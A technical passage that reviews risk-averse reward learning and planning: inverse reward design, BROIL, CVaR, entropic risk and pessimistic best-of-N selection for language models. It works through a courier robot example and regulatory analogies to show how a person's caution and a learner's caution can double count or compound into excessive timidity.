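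The robot with the parcel, for example, has been measuring from zero minutes lost. A broken parcel then counts as 40 minutes lost at worst and repacking loses 30, so it repacks. If it instead measures from the broken parcel, that outcome scores zero under both rewards. Repacking then loses 10 minutes more than breakage if damage is worth 20, and 10 fewer if damage is worth 40. The worst case for repacking is a loss of 10 and the worst case for breakage is zero, so the robot lets the parcel break, even though nothing about the courier or the evidence has changed.

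*Inverse Reward Design* describes the general problem. If one of two actions serves as the zero point, a worst-case planner will choose that action unless the other is better under every reward in the sample. Choosing the zero point therefore also sets the planner's default.

The researchers tried three reference points. The first gives the starting position the same score under every reward, so a very unsure robot tends to stay where it is. The second uses the average features of the robot's behaviour in training, so an unsure robot falls back on something like its old routes. The third subtracts a measure of how much reward is available overall, so it favours routes that compare well with the alternatives under every sampled reward. The second did best in their tests. They think this is because the training and test maps were similar, so a familiar-looking route was usually still available.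 They expect the best reference point to vary with the situation.

### Lavaland and the pot of gold

The test environment, Lavaland, is a grid of dirt, grass and lava in which the robot has to reach a target. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, which the engineer had not thought of. The researchers compared robots that followed the written reward literally with robots that inferred a posterior over possible rewards from it and planned for the worst case. They measured the share of runs in which each robot entered lava.

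In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava, but the written reward gave no usable information about it. In a second version, two sensors agreed during training, but in the test lava registered as the target on one and as grass on the other. A robot that took the reward literally might head for the lava, while the cautious one preferred a target on which both sensors agreed. In both versions, the cautious robots entered lava less often.

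Two harder versions removed the lava detector. The robot instead received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain, and the engineer based the reward only on examples of dirt, grass and target. When the engineer fitted the reward directly to the raw numbers, the results were much like those of the simple versions. When the engineer first trained a classifier to label each cell as one of the three known terrains, every method did considerably worse. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as target. The cautious robot's difficulty was that it had to find a reward, as a weighted sum of the raw numbers, that matched behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, and also work out how uncertain that reward was.

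These results show that the caution works against a hazard nobody foresaw. The researchers counted only visits to lava, so the results don't show how much the caution lengthened the robot's route. Every unfamiliar cell in Lavaland is also dangerous, so a robot that refused to touch anything new would get a perfect score.

The paper acknowledges that a robot that plans for the worst also avoids good things it has not seen before, "like a giant pot of gold". Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, calls this blindness to success. The worst-case rule scores a tile only by the lowest value in its range, so a tile that might be worth anything from −10 to 1,000 gets the same score as one that is certainly worth −10.

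Both papers propose asking the person. Liampas combines cautious planning with repeated questions about which of several rewards produces the best behaviour, so the robot is careful with new features only until the answers narrow its posterior. Knowing the spread helps even a planner that works with averages, because a robot that was certain of 24 would have no reason to ask. If asking the courier takes one minute, the robot can let the parcel break when she says 20 and repack it when she says 40. The average loss is then 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 30 + 1 = 23 minutes, one less than acting without asking.

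### Mixing the average with the tail

The worst case gives a reward with a probability of one in a thousand as much influence as one with a probability of a half. Brown and colleagues let the designer choose a position between that extreme and the plain average. Their method, Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), looks for the plan that maximises

λ · E[ψ] + (1 − λ) · CVaR[ψ],

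where ψ is the plan's score under a reward drawn from the posterior and λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 1 the robot plans on the average, and with λ = 0 it considers only the tail. For the parcel, with a tail fraction of 0.2, breakage costs 24λ + 40(1 − λ) minutes. The robot repacks when that exceeds 30, which happens when λ is below 0.625. A designer who raises λ above that point gets the 6 minutes back, and gives up the protection if damage really is worth 40.

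Brown and colleagues turn this into a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. Instead of choosing actions directly, the program chooses how often the robot takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The score under any one reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies. The requirement that the robot can only be where its earlier actions have taken it is also linear. For CVaR with tail fraction a, the program uses the formula

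CVaR[ψ] = max over σ of ( σ − E[max(0, σ − ψ)] / a ).

The number σ marks where the tail begins, and the expectation measures how far scores fall below it. Each sampled reward adds one variable for its shortfall and two linear constraints, so the problem stays linear. Solving a grid with 3,600 states took about two minutes on a laptop. Value at risk does not allow this linear formulation, and optimising it is NP-hard, meaning no efficient general method is known.

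Their first experiment concerns a factory machine that passes through four stages of ageing. At each stage the owner can replace parts, at a fairly predictable cost, or do nothing, at a cost that is low on average but has a long tail that grows with age. Brown and colleagues used no demonstrations and drew 2,000 rewards from a prior. They set the tail fraction at 0.01. With λ = 1 the best policy never replaces anything. With λ = 0 it replaces parts some of the time at the second and third stages, and always at the fourth. At values of λ between 0 and 1, they found that giving up a little average return greatly improved the worst 1% of cases.

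The second experiment starts from a single demonstration on a grid of white and red cells. The demonstrator walks through white cells to the exit and avoids red, which suggests that red is worse but doesn't show how much worse. From the top right corner, where the demonstrator never went, the shortest way out goes through red. The experiment again used 2,000 sampled rewards, with a tail fraction of 0.05. When the robot plans with the average reward, it takes the shortcut.

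The cautious robot's route depends on the reference point. Brown and colleagues tried two scores for ψ. The first is the return of the robot's plan, and the second is that return minus the demonstrator's return under the same reward, which makes the demonstrator the zero point. With λ = 0, the most cautious setting BROIL allows, the two scores lead to different routes even when the posterior and tail fraction are the same. The robot that uses the second score avoids red completely, because a reward that makes red very bad would lower the return of a robot that crossed red but not that of a demonstrator who never touched it. The robot that uses the first score goes through a red cell, because some of the sampled rewards penalize white cells heavily too, and under those a long walk through white is the bigger danger.

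BROIL scored higher in this experiment than two older methods, one that ignores risk and one that plans for the worst case. Brown and colleagues compared the methods on the sampled rewards, without choosing one as the true reward, and used the same scores that BROIL maximises. The comparison shows that the older methods fall short of the best achievable scores, but not that a BROIL robot would serve the demonstrator better. The posterior also relies on the standard model of choice, so a demonstrator's risk aversion would distort it before the planner adds any caution.

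*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to continuous movement, where the robot improves its behaviour by trial and error. After each batch of trials, the program scores the current behaviour under every sampled reward, then gives extra weight in the next update to the rewards under which that behaviour does worst. With λ = 0.8 and a tail fraction of 0.05, a reward in this worst-scoring tail counts six times as much as an equally probable reward outside it.

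In one of their tests, a robot can cut through a grey region with an unknown effect on its score. The effect is good on average (+5) but has a 5% chance of being −500. The robot goes straight through at high values of λ and around at low ones. At λ = 0, the most cautious setting, training became unstable, and the robot did worse than at λ = 0.2 both on average and in the tail.

Another test suggests that caution can improve performance. Javed and colleagues wanted a robot to collect rubbish in a white area and stay out of a grey border. They gave it three pairs of demonstrations, with the better one in each pair marked. Under the posterior, the better demonstrations could have been better because of the rubbish or because they spent more time in the white area. A robot that planned on the average reward valued rubbish and white cells about equally and collected 1.6 pieces per episode. The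 cautious robot inferred the posterior in the same way, but its plan also had to do well under rewards that made white cells worthless or bad. It collected 8.4 pieces per episode and spent 0.1 steps in the grey border, compared with 1.2 for the other robot.

Here caution counteracted a misleading average, so it brought a gain without an offsetting loss. The figures somewhat overstate the method's performance, because Javed and colleagues report results for the best value of λ they tried. They also tested a system that is cautious about chance in the world but learns only one reward. It collected 1.1 pieces, but it differs from the other systems in both how it learns and what it is cautious about.

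### A threshold on uncertainty

The methods described so far consider many possible rewards during planning. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* chooses one cautious reward before the robot sets off, so planning takes less computation. In the study, grass, mud and asphalt can each have a weight of −2, −1, 0 or 1, which gives 64 possible rewards. For each terrain, the method computes the entropy of the posterior over its weight, scaled from 0 (certainty) to 1 (all values equally likely). If the entropy reaches a threshold, the terrain gets the lowest weight, −2. Otherwise it gets its posterior average.

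A person drove a simulated robot almost entirely on asphalt, in an area without mud. The researchers then tested the robot on three routes with mud, running each method five times on each route. They tried a uniform prior and an informed one that encoded a preference between terrains. They compared these with maximum entropy IRL, a standard method that produces a single reward.

| | Uniform prior | Informed prior | Maximum entropy IRL |
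|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1: time in mud | 21% | 6% | 31% |
| Route 1: path length | 336 | 343 | 327 |
| Route 2: time in mud | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Route 2: path length | 436 | 431 | 267 |
| Route 3: time in mud | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Route 3: path length | 455 | 493 | 465 |

The effect of avoiding mud on path length varied a great deal. On the second route, the robot with the uniform prior travelled 63% further than the robot that ignored its uncertainty. On the third, it avoided the mud entirely and took a slightly shorter path than the other robot.

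These results are not evidence for the threshold, because no terrain reached it. The researchers set it at 0.99, and the highest entropy was 0.981, for mud under the uniform prior. Every weight in the test was therefore a posterior average, which ignores the spread. The robots avoided mud because the four permitted weights have a mean of −0.5, so an unseen terrain starts with a negative score. Mud ended at −0.69 under the uniform prior and −1.25 under the informed one. Maximum entropy IRL left mud at its initial value of 0, which was higher than the −0.30 it had learned for grass, so the robot using it drove through mud to avoid grass.

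Under the uniform prior, a threshold of 0.95 would have triggered the rule for both grass and mud, giving each a weight of −2. The robot would then have treated the two terrains as equally bad, even though their average weights were −0.26 for grass and −0.69 for mud. A small change in the threshold would therefore have taken the rule from having no effect to erasing this difference.

Entropy is also an odd trigger for caution, because it measures how evenly the probability is spread over the values and ignores how far apart they are. The robot with 0.8 on 20 minutes and 0.2 on 40 has an entropy of 0.72, while the one with 0.95 on 20 and 0.05 on 100 has an entropy of 0.29. Using entropy as the trigger would therefore give the second robot less reason to be careful, although it has far more to lose if it is wrong.

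### Subtracting the spread

A planner can also lower each score in proportion to its standard deviation. Bajgar and colleagues did this in the small grid with one unknown tile, where subtracting two standard deviations made the learner go around the tile. By the learner's own average estimate, crossing was worth 8.0 points and the detour 5.2, so it gave up 2.8 points. Subtracting only one standard deviation would have left crossing at about 5.35, still just ahead of the detour.

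This rule handles the pot of gold even worse than the worst-case rule does, because it penalises good surprises along with bad ones. Suppose a tile is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Its average and standard deviation are both 50, so the rule scores it at −50. The robot would rather step on a tile where it is certain to lose 40 points, although it cannot lose any on the first tile. This violates monotonicity, the first axiom for coherent risk measures. CVaR and the worst-case rule satisfy the axiom and never score the tile below 0.

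Bajgar and colleagues used CVaR with a tail fraction of 0.1 for their larger test, on 100 random grids. This test shows most clearly what is lost by planning cautiously, because they ran the average planner and the cautious planner on three posteriors. The first came from ValueWalk, a slow sampling method that they use as a reference for the exact posterior, the second from their own faster approximation, and the third from AVRIL, an older approximation. The best policy again scores 100 under the true reward, but a policy's average score over the posterior can exceed 100.

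| Posterior and planner | Score under the true reward | Average over the reference posterior | Worst tenth of the reference posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, average | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| Bajgar and colleagues, average | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| Bajgar and colleagues, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, average | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

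With the reference posterior, caution lowers the average score by 4.4 points and raises the score in the worst tenth by 2.2, while the score under the true reward hardly changes. With the faster approximation, caution lowers the average by 16.8 points and raises the worst tenth by only 0.7, well within the margin of error. Bajgar and colleagues take this as a sign that their approximation is less accurate in the tail of the posterior than in the middle. A planner that uses CVaR depends on the tail, so it gave up real reward to guard against the wrong cases.

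AVRIL's posterior, by contrast, was badly overconfident, with 90% intervals that contained the true reward only 52% of the time. Planning on its average did worse than acting at random, and the cautious planner recovered much of the loss. Still, the cautious planner's 36.7 is far below what either of the better posteriors achieved without caution, so the effort would have been better spent improving the posterior.

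### Choosing among a language model's answers

The same idea now appears in work on language models. Developers commonly train a reward model on people's comparisons between pairs of answers, then use it to score new answers. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers to a question and the system returns the one with the highest estimated reward. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, propose a pessimistic version that returns the answer with the highest lower confidence bound:

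estimated reward − q · √(φᵀS²φ / n).

Here φ describes the answer as a list of numbers, n is the number of comparisons, and S² measures how poorly the comparisons determine each direction in the space of answers. The constant q sets the confidence level. An answer unlike anything in the comparisons gets a large deduction. If one answer has an estimate of 1.4 and a deduction of 0.9, and another has an estimate of 1.0 and a deduction of 0.3, the system returns the second, because 0.7 is higher than 0.5.

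This method becomes less cautious as evidence accumulates, and four times as many comparisons halve the deduction. Liu and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall from the best available answer shrinks at the same rate, in proportion to 1/√n for n comparisons. The comparisons need not cover the bad answers, but the bound depends on how well they cover the best ones. The guarantee is therefore loosest when the best answer is of an unfamiliar kind, as with the pot of gold.

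The reference-point problem also arises here. Comparisons fix only the differences between answers, but the formula calculates a separate deduction for each answer, measured from an arbitrary zero point in φ. Adding the same list of numbers to every φ would leave every comparison unchanged but could change which answer has the highest bound. Bounding each answer's difference from a reference answer would avoid this, but would require choosing the reference.

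Liu and colleagues trained their reward model on 80% of 42,306 comparisons from a dataset with 1,500 participants in 75 countries. The model allows for differences in how reliable people's judgements are. They used a language model to generate 128 answers to each of 805 prompts, and tested the pessimistic rule on four variants of best-of-N selection with five values of N. They scored the chosen answers with a separate, stronger reward model.

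The pessimistic rule did better in 17 of the 20 comparisons. With plain best-of-N selection it did better at every N, for instance by 249.7 to 244.3 when choosing among all 128 answers. The differences were small, with a largest gain of about 3% in any variant and three losses of around 0.5% or less. Without margins of error, it is hard to tell how much of the gain would appear again if the experiment were repeated. The judge was also a model trained on human preferences, so it may share some of the first model's errors, and pessimism about unfamiliar answers would be hardest to assess where both models are wrong.

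## How the two cautions add up to excessive timidity

The planners described so far took the posterior as given. When the posterior comes from watching a risk-averse person, her caution can combine with the planner's in four ways. A learner double counts if it builds her risk aversion into the reward and adds it again when planning. It can also double count if it treats her absence from a place both as evidence that the place is bad and as a lack of evidence about it. The learner compounds two real uncertainties if her caution leaves it unsure what she values, or if it plans for the worst outcomes under the worst rewards. Double counting is always a mistake, but compounding is a mistake only when the result is more cautious than the person would want.

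### Caution in the reward and again in the planner

The robot that mistook the courier for risk-neutral counted caution twice. With an inferred penalty of 100 minutes and a planner set to a tail fraction of 0.2, it valued the shortcut at 4 + 500p minutes, where p is the chance of damage. It therefore refused the shortcut when that chance was above 1.6%, while the courier refuses it only above 8%.

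The gap is wide because the two adjustments multiply. The courier's tail fraction gives an accident 5 times its plain weight, and the inferred penalty already includes that factor. The planner multiplies by 5 again, so the robot gives an accident 25 times its plain weight. The more cautious the person, the more the robot exaggerates her caution. Counting the factor twice would raise the weight from 1.25 to about 1.56 for a mildly cautious person with a tail fraction of 0.8, but from 10 to 100 for a person with a tail fraction of 0.1.

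Either adjustment alone would have been harmless on these two routes. With both, the robot takes the detour whenever the chance of damage is between 1.6% and 8%. When the chance is 2%, the detour leaves her 6 minutes worse off per trip by her own cautious valuation, and 7.6 minutes worse off by the plain average.

*The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) describes a similar problem in how the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated cancer risks. The agency's assessors chose a high figure at one step after another. They often assumed that factories ran at full capacity, and their exposure models implied that people spent all their time outdoors. They converted doses from mice to humans by surface area instead of weight, which raises the estimate about 13-fold. If a risk is the product of five independent factors, and the assessor sets each at twice its expected value, the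 estimate is 32 times too high. For one dry-cleaning chemical, switching between two plausible values for each of three factors changed the estimate by a factor of 35,000.

Most of that is compounding, because the factors concern different unknowns. Double counting becomes possible at the next stage, where the agency's policy makers usually received only the upper bound, without the most likely figure. A policy maker who adds a safety margin to that number makes the same mistake as the robot's engineer, because the number already includes a margin. Nichols and Zeckhauser also argue that such caution may reduce safety overall. Assessors exaggerate some risks far more than others, so regulators may spend their effort on the wrong ones.

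### Avoidance read twice

A cautious person also affects which places the learner sees. Suppose an alley would take 9 minutes, but the courier always takes a 12-minute detour instead. The robot concludes that avoiding the alley is worth at least 3 minutes to her. Its average estimate is 5, so it counts the alley as 14 minutes. If its planner also adds 4 minutes for any street with no recorded visits, the total becomes 18. When roadworks lengthen the detour to 16 minutes, the robot still takes it, although by its own estimate the alley is 2 minutes better.

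The 4-minute surcharge treats the alley as a street the robot knows nothing about, but the robot has already used her avoidance of the alley to arrive at the 5 minutes. A surcharge based on the posterior would be easier to defend, because it would depend on what the robot still doesn't know after using that evidence, which a count of visits does not measure. The alley's drawback might be 4 minutes or 15, and a planner can reasonably allow for that doubt once.

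*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* comes close to this double reading. The method builds on earlier work that gave higher rewards to terrain the demonstrator visited more often, and adds the assumption that less-visited terrain is more uncertain. Grass scored 0.974 out of 1 for uncertainty, almost as high as mud, which the researchers attribute to the driver avoiding grass. A stricter threshold of 0.95 would have given both terrains the lowest weight, so the robot would have treated terrain the driver had seen and rejected exactly like terrain the driver had never encountered.

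Even so, this would not be double counting in the strict sense. The lowest weight replaces the average instead of adding to it, and the driver's avoidance had not pulled the average down, since grass ended above its starting point. The method would have counted the avoidance once, with the largest penalty available.

The grid experiment of Brown and colleagues is a clearer case. The most cautious robot avoided red cells completely only when its score was measured against the demonstrator's. An invented example with two equally likely rewards shows how this comparison has that effect. Under reward A, the robot loses 1 point for each white cell it crosses and 10 for each red cell. Under reward B, it loses 4 for white and 5 for red. The demonstrator, scored the same way, crossed five white cells. The robot starts somewhere else and can either take a shortcut through two white cells and a red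 one or go round through six white ones.

| | Reward A | Reward B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, cost | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| Way round, cost | 6 | 24 | 24 |
| Shortcut, cost minus demonstrator's | 7 | −7 | 7 |
| Way round, cost minus demonstrator's | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The worst case favours the shortcut when routes are scored by cost, but the way round when they are scored against the demonstrator. If white cells turn out to have a high cost, the demonstrator incurred it too, so most of that danger cancels in the comparison, but the danger of red cells remains. A planner that used averages instead of worst cases would prefer the shortcut by 2.5 under either score.

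The demonstrator's avoidance of red therefore affects the plan twice. It puts red below white in the posterior's ranking and leaves red as the main danger in the comparison. Choosing her as the reference point can bring back some of the attitude to risk that Brown and colleagues meant to leave out.

This is not necessarily an error. Brown and colleagues cite research showing that regret, the shortfall against a reference policy, is the more appropriate objective when a good one is available. If the demonstrator had a sound reason to avoid red, her route is a sensible standard. But if she avoided red because she dislikes taking chances, the robot picks up that dislike twice, from the reward and from the standard. The grid experiment cannot show which applies, because every move in it has a guaranteed outcome.

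### Less evidence from a cautious person

Now suppose the robot correctly models the courier's risk aversion, with a tail fraction of 0.2. Before observing her, it assigns equal probability to damage being worth 20 minutes or 100. It sees her refuse the yard at a 10% chance of damage. She would treat the shortcut as equivalent to 14 minutes if damage were worth 20, and 54 if it were worth 100. Both exceed the detour's 12, so she would refuse either way if she never made mistakes, and her refusal would leave the robot's probabilities unchanged. If she sometimes makes mistakes, as in the standard model with β = 1, her refusal raises the probability that damage is worth 100 minutes from 50% to about 53%.

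A risk-neutral person's refusal at 10% would have been far more informative. That person would count the shortcut as 6 minutes if damage counted as 20 and as 14 if it counted as 100, so a refusal would point strongly to 100. The courier would choose differently under the two figures only when the chance of damage is between 1.6% and 8%. For a risk-neutral person the range is 8% to 40%, which is five times as wide. If the chance of damage were spread evenly between 0 and 40% across days, the courier's choice would be informative on about one day in six, and the risk-neutral person's on four days in five.

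Her caution therefore tends to leave the robot with a wider posterior, and a planner that is cautious about its posterior then becomes more timid. This is compounding rather than double-counting, because the robot penalizes each uncertainty only once, even though her caution causes part of its doubt.

In *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhou (2025) studied a learner that is unsure of the transition probabilities and takes CVaR over its posterior. They proved that this learner undervalues its policy on average, and that the shortfall shrinks as data accumulates, in proportion to 1/√N for N observations. The shortfall also grows with the learner's caution. Before discounting, the learner subtracts about 1.4 standard errors in each state at a tail fraction of 0.2, and about 2.1 at 0.05.

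However, the theorem assumes that observations of every state grow in proportion to the total, which is not guaranteed when a learner watches the courier. If she never slips, further refusals at 10% do not change the posterior, so the robot remains just as cautious.

A learner that can ask questions about the reward can lose its timidity quickly. In simulations by Liampas, cautious planners that were still uncertain about the reward stayed close to their starting point and gave up a good deal of reward. This loss disappeared abruptly once the answers left little doubt about the reward, at about the same time as a planner using plain averages reached the best possible score. But a program with access to the true reward answered the questions, and Liampas notes that a person would find them harder.

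### A tail within a tail

On a day with a 2% chance of damage, the robot that is torn between 20 and 100 minutes has four ways to value the shortcut:

| | Average over accidents | Worst fifth over accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the posterior (damage worth 60) | 5.2 | 10 |
| Worst case over the posterior (damage worth 100) | 6 | 14 |

Again, only the last figure is more than the detour's 12 minutes. The four numbers are the same as on the 5% day when the doubt about the penalty was narrower, between 20 and 40, because only the product of chance and penalty matters: 2% of 60 and 5% of 24 are both 1.2. So greater doubt about the penalty can make the robot take the detour even when the chance of damage is lower.

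The two cautions add more together than they do separately. Caution about accidents alone adds 4.8 minutes to the baseline of 5.2, and caution about the reward alone adds 0.8, so the separate increases sum to 5.6. Applied together, they add 8.8. The extra 3.2 minutes arise because the planner applies its fivefold weight on accidents to a penalty that it has already raised from 60 to 100. A designer who tested each setting separately would see the robot take the shortcut both times and would have no warning of what happens when the settings are combined.

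When there are many possible rewards, a designer would normally use a tail for them too. Suppose the robot plans for the worst 20% of outcomes under the worst 5% of rewards. Each setting sounds moderate, but if accidents are independent of the reward, the robot is planning for cases with a joint probability of 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%.

To see what that does, take a 5% chance of damage and a posterior with probability 0.95 on 20 minutes and 0.05 on 100. The nested rule looks only at the reward on which damage is worth 100, and values the shortcut at 4 + 0.25 × 100 = 29 minutes. A planner could instead put all the combinations of reward and outcome into a single list and average over the worst part of it:

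| Rule | Value of the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Worst 20% of all combinations | 10 |
| Worst 5% of all combinations | 28 |
| Worst 20% of outcomes under the worst 5% of rewards | 29 |
| Worst 1% of all combinations | 44 |

The nested rule is less severe than a single tail of 1%, because three quarters of the cases it covers are days when nothing breaks. But it is much more severe than a single tail of 20%, and it turns a clear preference for the shortcut into a clear preference for the detour.

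Risk analysts call this effect compounded conservatism. Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, showed that if an analyst multiplies several independent inputs, each set at a given upper percentile, the product lies at a more extreme percentile of its true distribution. The size of the shift depends on the number of inputs, how uncertain each is, and the percentile chosen. For example, if two equally uncertain inputs follow the lognormal distribution, which Bogen uses as an illustration, and both are at their 95th percentile, their product is at about its 99th percentile. The product of five such inputs is at about its 99.99th.

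Tails can also nest over time. The planner that Wang and Zhou study applies its risk measure again at every step, as if the unknown quantities were drawn afresh each time. With a tail fraction of 0.05, applying the measure over three steps leaves only one case in 8,000 under consideration. This counts the learner's ignorance repeatedly, even when the unknown quantity stays the same.

### The same sum with variances

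A different risk measure makes it easier to separate compounding from double counting. The exponential, or entropic, risk of an uncertain cost C is

(1/h) × log E[e^(hC)],

where h is positive and a larger h means more caution. The exponential gives high costs extra weight before the averaging. If C follows a normal distribution, the formula reduces to the mean plus h/2 times the variance.

Suppose the person has coefficient h, and the cost varies from day to day with a known variance, the outcome variance. She would value the plan at its mean cost plus h/2 times that variance. The learner doesn't know the mean cost, and its posterior over it is also normal, with a spread that we can call the reward variance. If the learner applies its own coefficient l to that doubt, the result is

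mean cost + (h/2) × outcome variance + (l/2) × reward variance.

Each uncertainty appears once. With a mean of 10, an outcome variance of 4, a reward variance of 1, and h = l = 1, the cost is 10 + 2 + 0.5 = 12.5.

The learner can easily count the same risk twice. Its total variance for the day's cost is 4 + 1 = 5, where 4 comes from the outcome and 1 from the learner's own ignorance. If it adds a penalty of 2 for the person's risk aversion and then applies l to the total variance, it gets 10 + 2 + 2.5 = 14.5. This includes a second penalty of 2 for the outcome variance, which has nothing to do with the learner's ignorance. The correct total is 12.5, so the double count leads the learner to reject the plan for an alternative that costs 13 for certain, even though the plan is better.

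The two legitimate charges add in this formula, whereas they multiplied in the yard example, because the learner is uncertain about different things. Here it is uncertain about the mean cost, while the size of the day-to-day variation is known. In the yard it is uncertain about how bad an accident is, so a higher accident penalty also makes the outcomes more variable.

Economists and machine-learning researchers have both worked with parts of this formula. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Ruffino, in *Alpha as Ambiguity*, derive a mean-variance rule for investors that adjusts for model uncertainty. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis use an exponential utility to make a planner averse to its own ignorance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the learner's half of the formula for language models. They imagine an adversary who can shift probability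 towards low rewards but is penalized for each departure from the posterior. The worst the adversary can do equals the entropic risk of the reward, which for a normal posterior is the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

The formula breaks the axiom of positive homogeneity, because multiplying every cost by 10 multiplies the variance charges by 100. A coefficient that suits small costs can be far too cautious for large ones, which is close to an objection that Singh and colleagues raise against utility curves in general. The formula is also wrong when the posterior is far from normal. Hahami and colleagues consider ten reward models, eight that rate an answer highly and two that flag it as bad. If the scores are 1 and 0, the mean is 0.8 and the variance is 0.16. With a coefficient of 20, the variance formula gives 0.8 − 10 × 0.16 = −0.8, which is lower than any of the ten models' scores.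 The exact entropic value is 0.08. A designer who uses variances as a shortcut can therefore make a planner more pessimistic than the worst case, even without counting anything twice.

### When the extra caution is justified

The courier might really consider damage as bad as losing 100 minutes, in which case she too would drive round on a 2% day. The 14 in the corner of the table would then be the right number to plan with, and only someone who already knew that she considers damage as bad as losing 20 minutes could call it timid.

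That is a fair objection to calling compounding an error, but it does not show that the robot should drive round. If damage is worth 20 minutes, driving round leaves her 6 minutes worse off by her own valuation. If damage is worth 100, it leaves her 2 minutes better off. At the robot's even odds, she loses an average of 2 minutes a trip, and the detour is worthwhile on average only if the probability of 100 exceeds 75%. If the higher figure were 500 minutes, the yard would count as 54, the detour would save her 42, and a probability of one in eight would be enough. The worst-case rule drives round whether the higher figure is 100 or 500, and whatever the probabilities, so the robot can't use it to tell a sensible precaution from a wasteful one.

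*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) gives a more general defence of pessimism. It bounds how far a policy chosen using a fixed dataset can fall short of the best one. The bound has two parts. The first is small if there is at least one good policy whose value the learner does not underestimate by much. The second is the learner's largest overestimate of any policy. A learner that picks whichever policy looks best tends to pick one it has overestimated, so a single large overestimate can ruin the choice.

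Suppose the robot can choose among ten alleys that each actually take 15 minutes, and its estimate for each is equally likely to be 10 or 20. The estimates are right on average, but at least one will almost certainly be 10, and the robot will choose that 15-minute alley over a 12-minute detour. Adding 3 minutes to every alley's estimate prevents this. The robot needs such a correction more when it has more options or rougher estimates. Buckman and colleagues argue that most real tasks are like this, with many bad policies, few good ones and too little data to judge most of them.

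This is a good argument for caution about the learner's own errors, whoever it learns from. It is weaker for the courier's robot, which has only two routes and knows the cost of one of them exactly. A posterior with a sound prior would also have already corrected for much of the problem by pulling extreme estimates towards the middle. Even Buckman and colleagues say that the best degree of pessimism generally lies between none and the maximum. Their guarantee keeps improving up to the maximum, so the reason to stop short must be performance in ordinary cases, which a guarantee about bad cases does not measure.

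The argument also doesn't settle how cautious the learner should be once the calculation includes the person's own caution. In the table for the 2% day, planning for the worst reward adds 0.8 minutes to the valuation if the planner averages over accidents, and 4 minutes if it uses the courier's tail fraction, so the same setting has five times the effect. A designer who chose this setting while testing with a risk-neutral person would need to choose again for the courier.

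Regulators had a similar debate about whether to give up their layers of caution. Resources' *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative* accepts that the evidence for some reforms was compelling, but warns against hasty or piecemeal changes and argues that the case against conservatism rested partly on flawed assumptions. The warning applies to robots to some extent, because an engineer who deletes one of a system's two cautions without checking whether they cover the same risk may remove the only protection against a different one. None of these defences applies to the robot that refuses the yard at 1.6%, because its second adjustment covers no further risk.

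### What experiments have tested

No published experiment in robotics or language model training appears to vary the person's caution and the learner's together. The driving studies by Singh and colleagues modelled people's caution but added no penalty for uncertainty about their costs. The grid tests by Bajgar and colleagues varied the planner's caution, but with a demonstrator who was indifferent to risk. The claim that the two kinds of caution interact is based on calculations like the ones above, which follow from the definitions but do not show how often real systems are set up this way or how much performance they lose.

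Language-model researchers have studied each source of caution separately. *Humanline* (2025) reports a proof that the common training objectives contain prospect theory's model of people, in which losses weigh more than gains. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) finds that identically configured reward models give inconsistent scores, and makes training more conservative where the variance is high. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on a method that trains a model on the average score of its worst responses, which is caution about outcomes. A developer could combine all three without noticing that people's aversion to loss was already in the objective.

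Research on offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed record and cannot experiment, comes closer to studying the two cautions together. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022) describes earlier systems that used one technique to avoid unfamiliar situations and another to avoid losses due to chance, and replaces the two techniques with a single aversion to both risks. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) keeps pessimism about limited data and extends it from plain averages to a broad family of risk measures. In both papers, the designer chooses how the system treats outcome risk instead of having the system infer this from a person, so the system cannot wrongly count a person's caution as part of the reward.

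The experiment closest in design is in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). It uses models that score each step of a language model's reasoning by the chance that the step will lead to a correct answer. These scores can be wrong because the scoring model had too little training data. They can also be too high because the training examples came from a stronger language model than the one now solving the problem. To correct for both, Qiao and colleagues train several scorers, give more weight to those that seem reliable for the step in question, and then shift weight towards those that give lower scores.

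They tested the system by having it choose among 16 answers on four benchmarks of reasoning about images, and then removed each correction in turn:

| System | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both corrections | 56.5% |
| Without the reliability correction | 55.9% |
| Without the shift to lower scores | 55.7% |
| Standard scoring model | 55.0% |

Here two corrections for uncertainty worked better than one, and nothing suggests that together they overcorrected. Their gains were roughly additive, although this comparison uses the standard model as the system with neither correction. It is an imperfect substitute because it has a single scorer and more training data. The differences are also small. On a single benchmark, the full system's accuracy varied by 0.5 to 1.1 points between training runs, about as much as removing a correction changed it.

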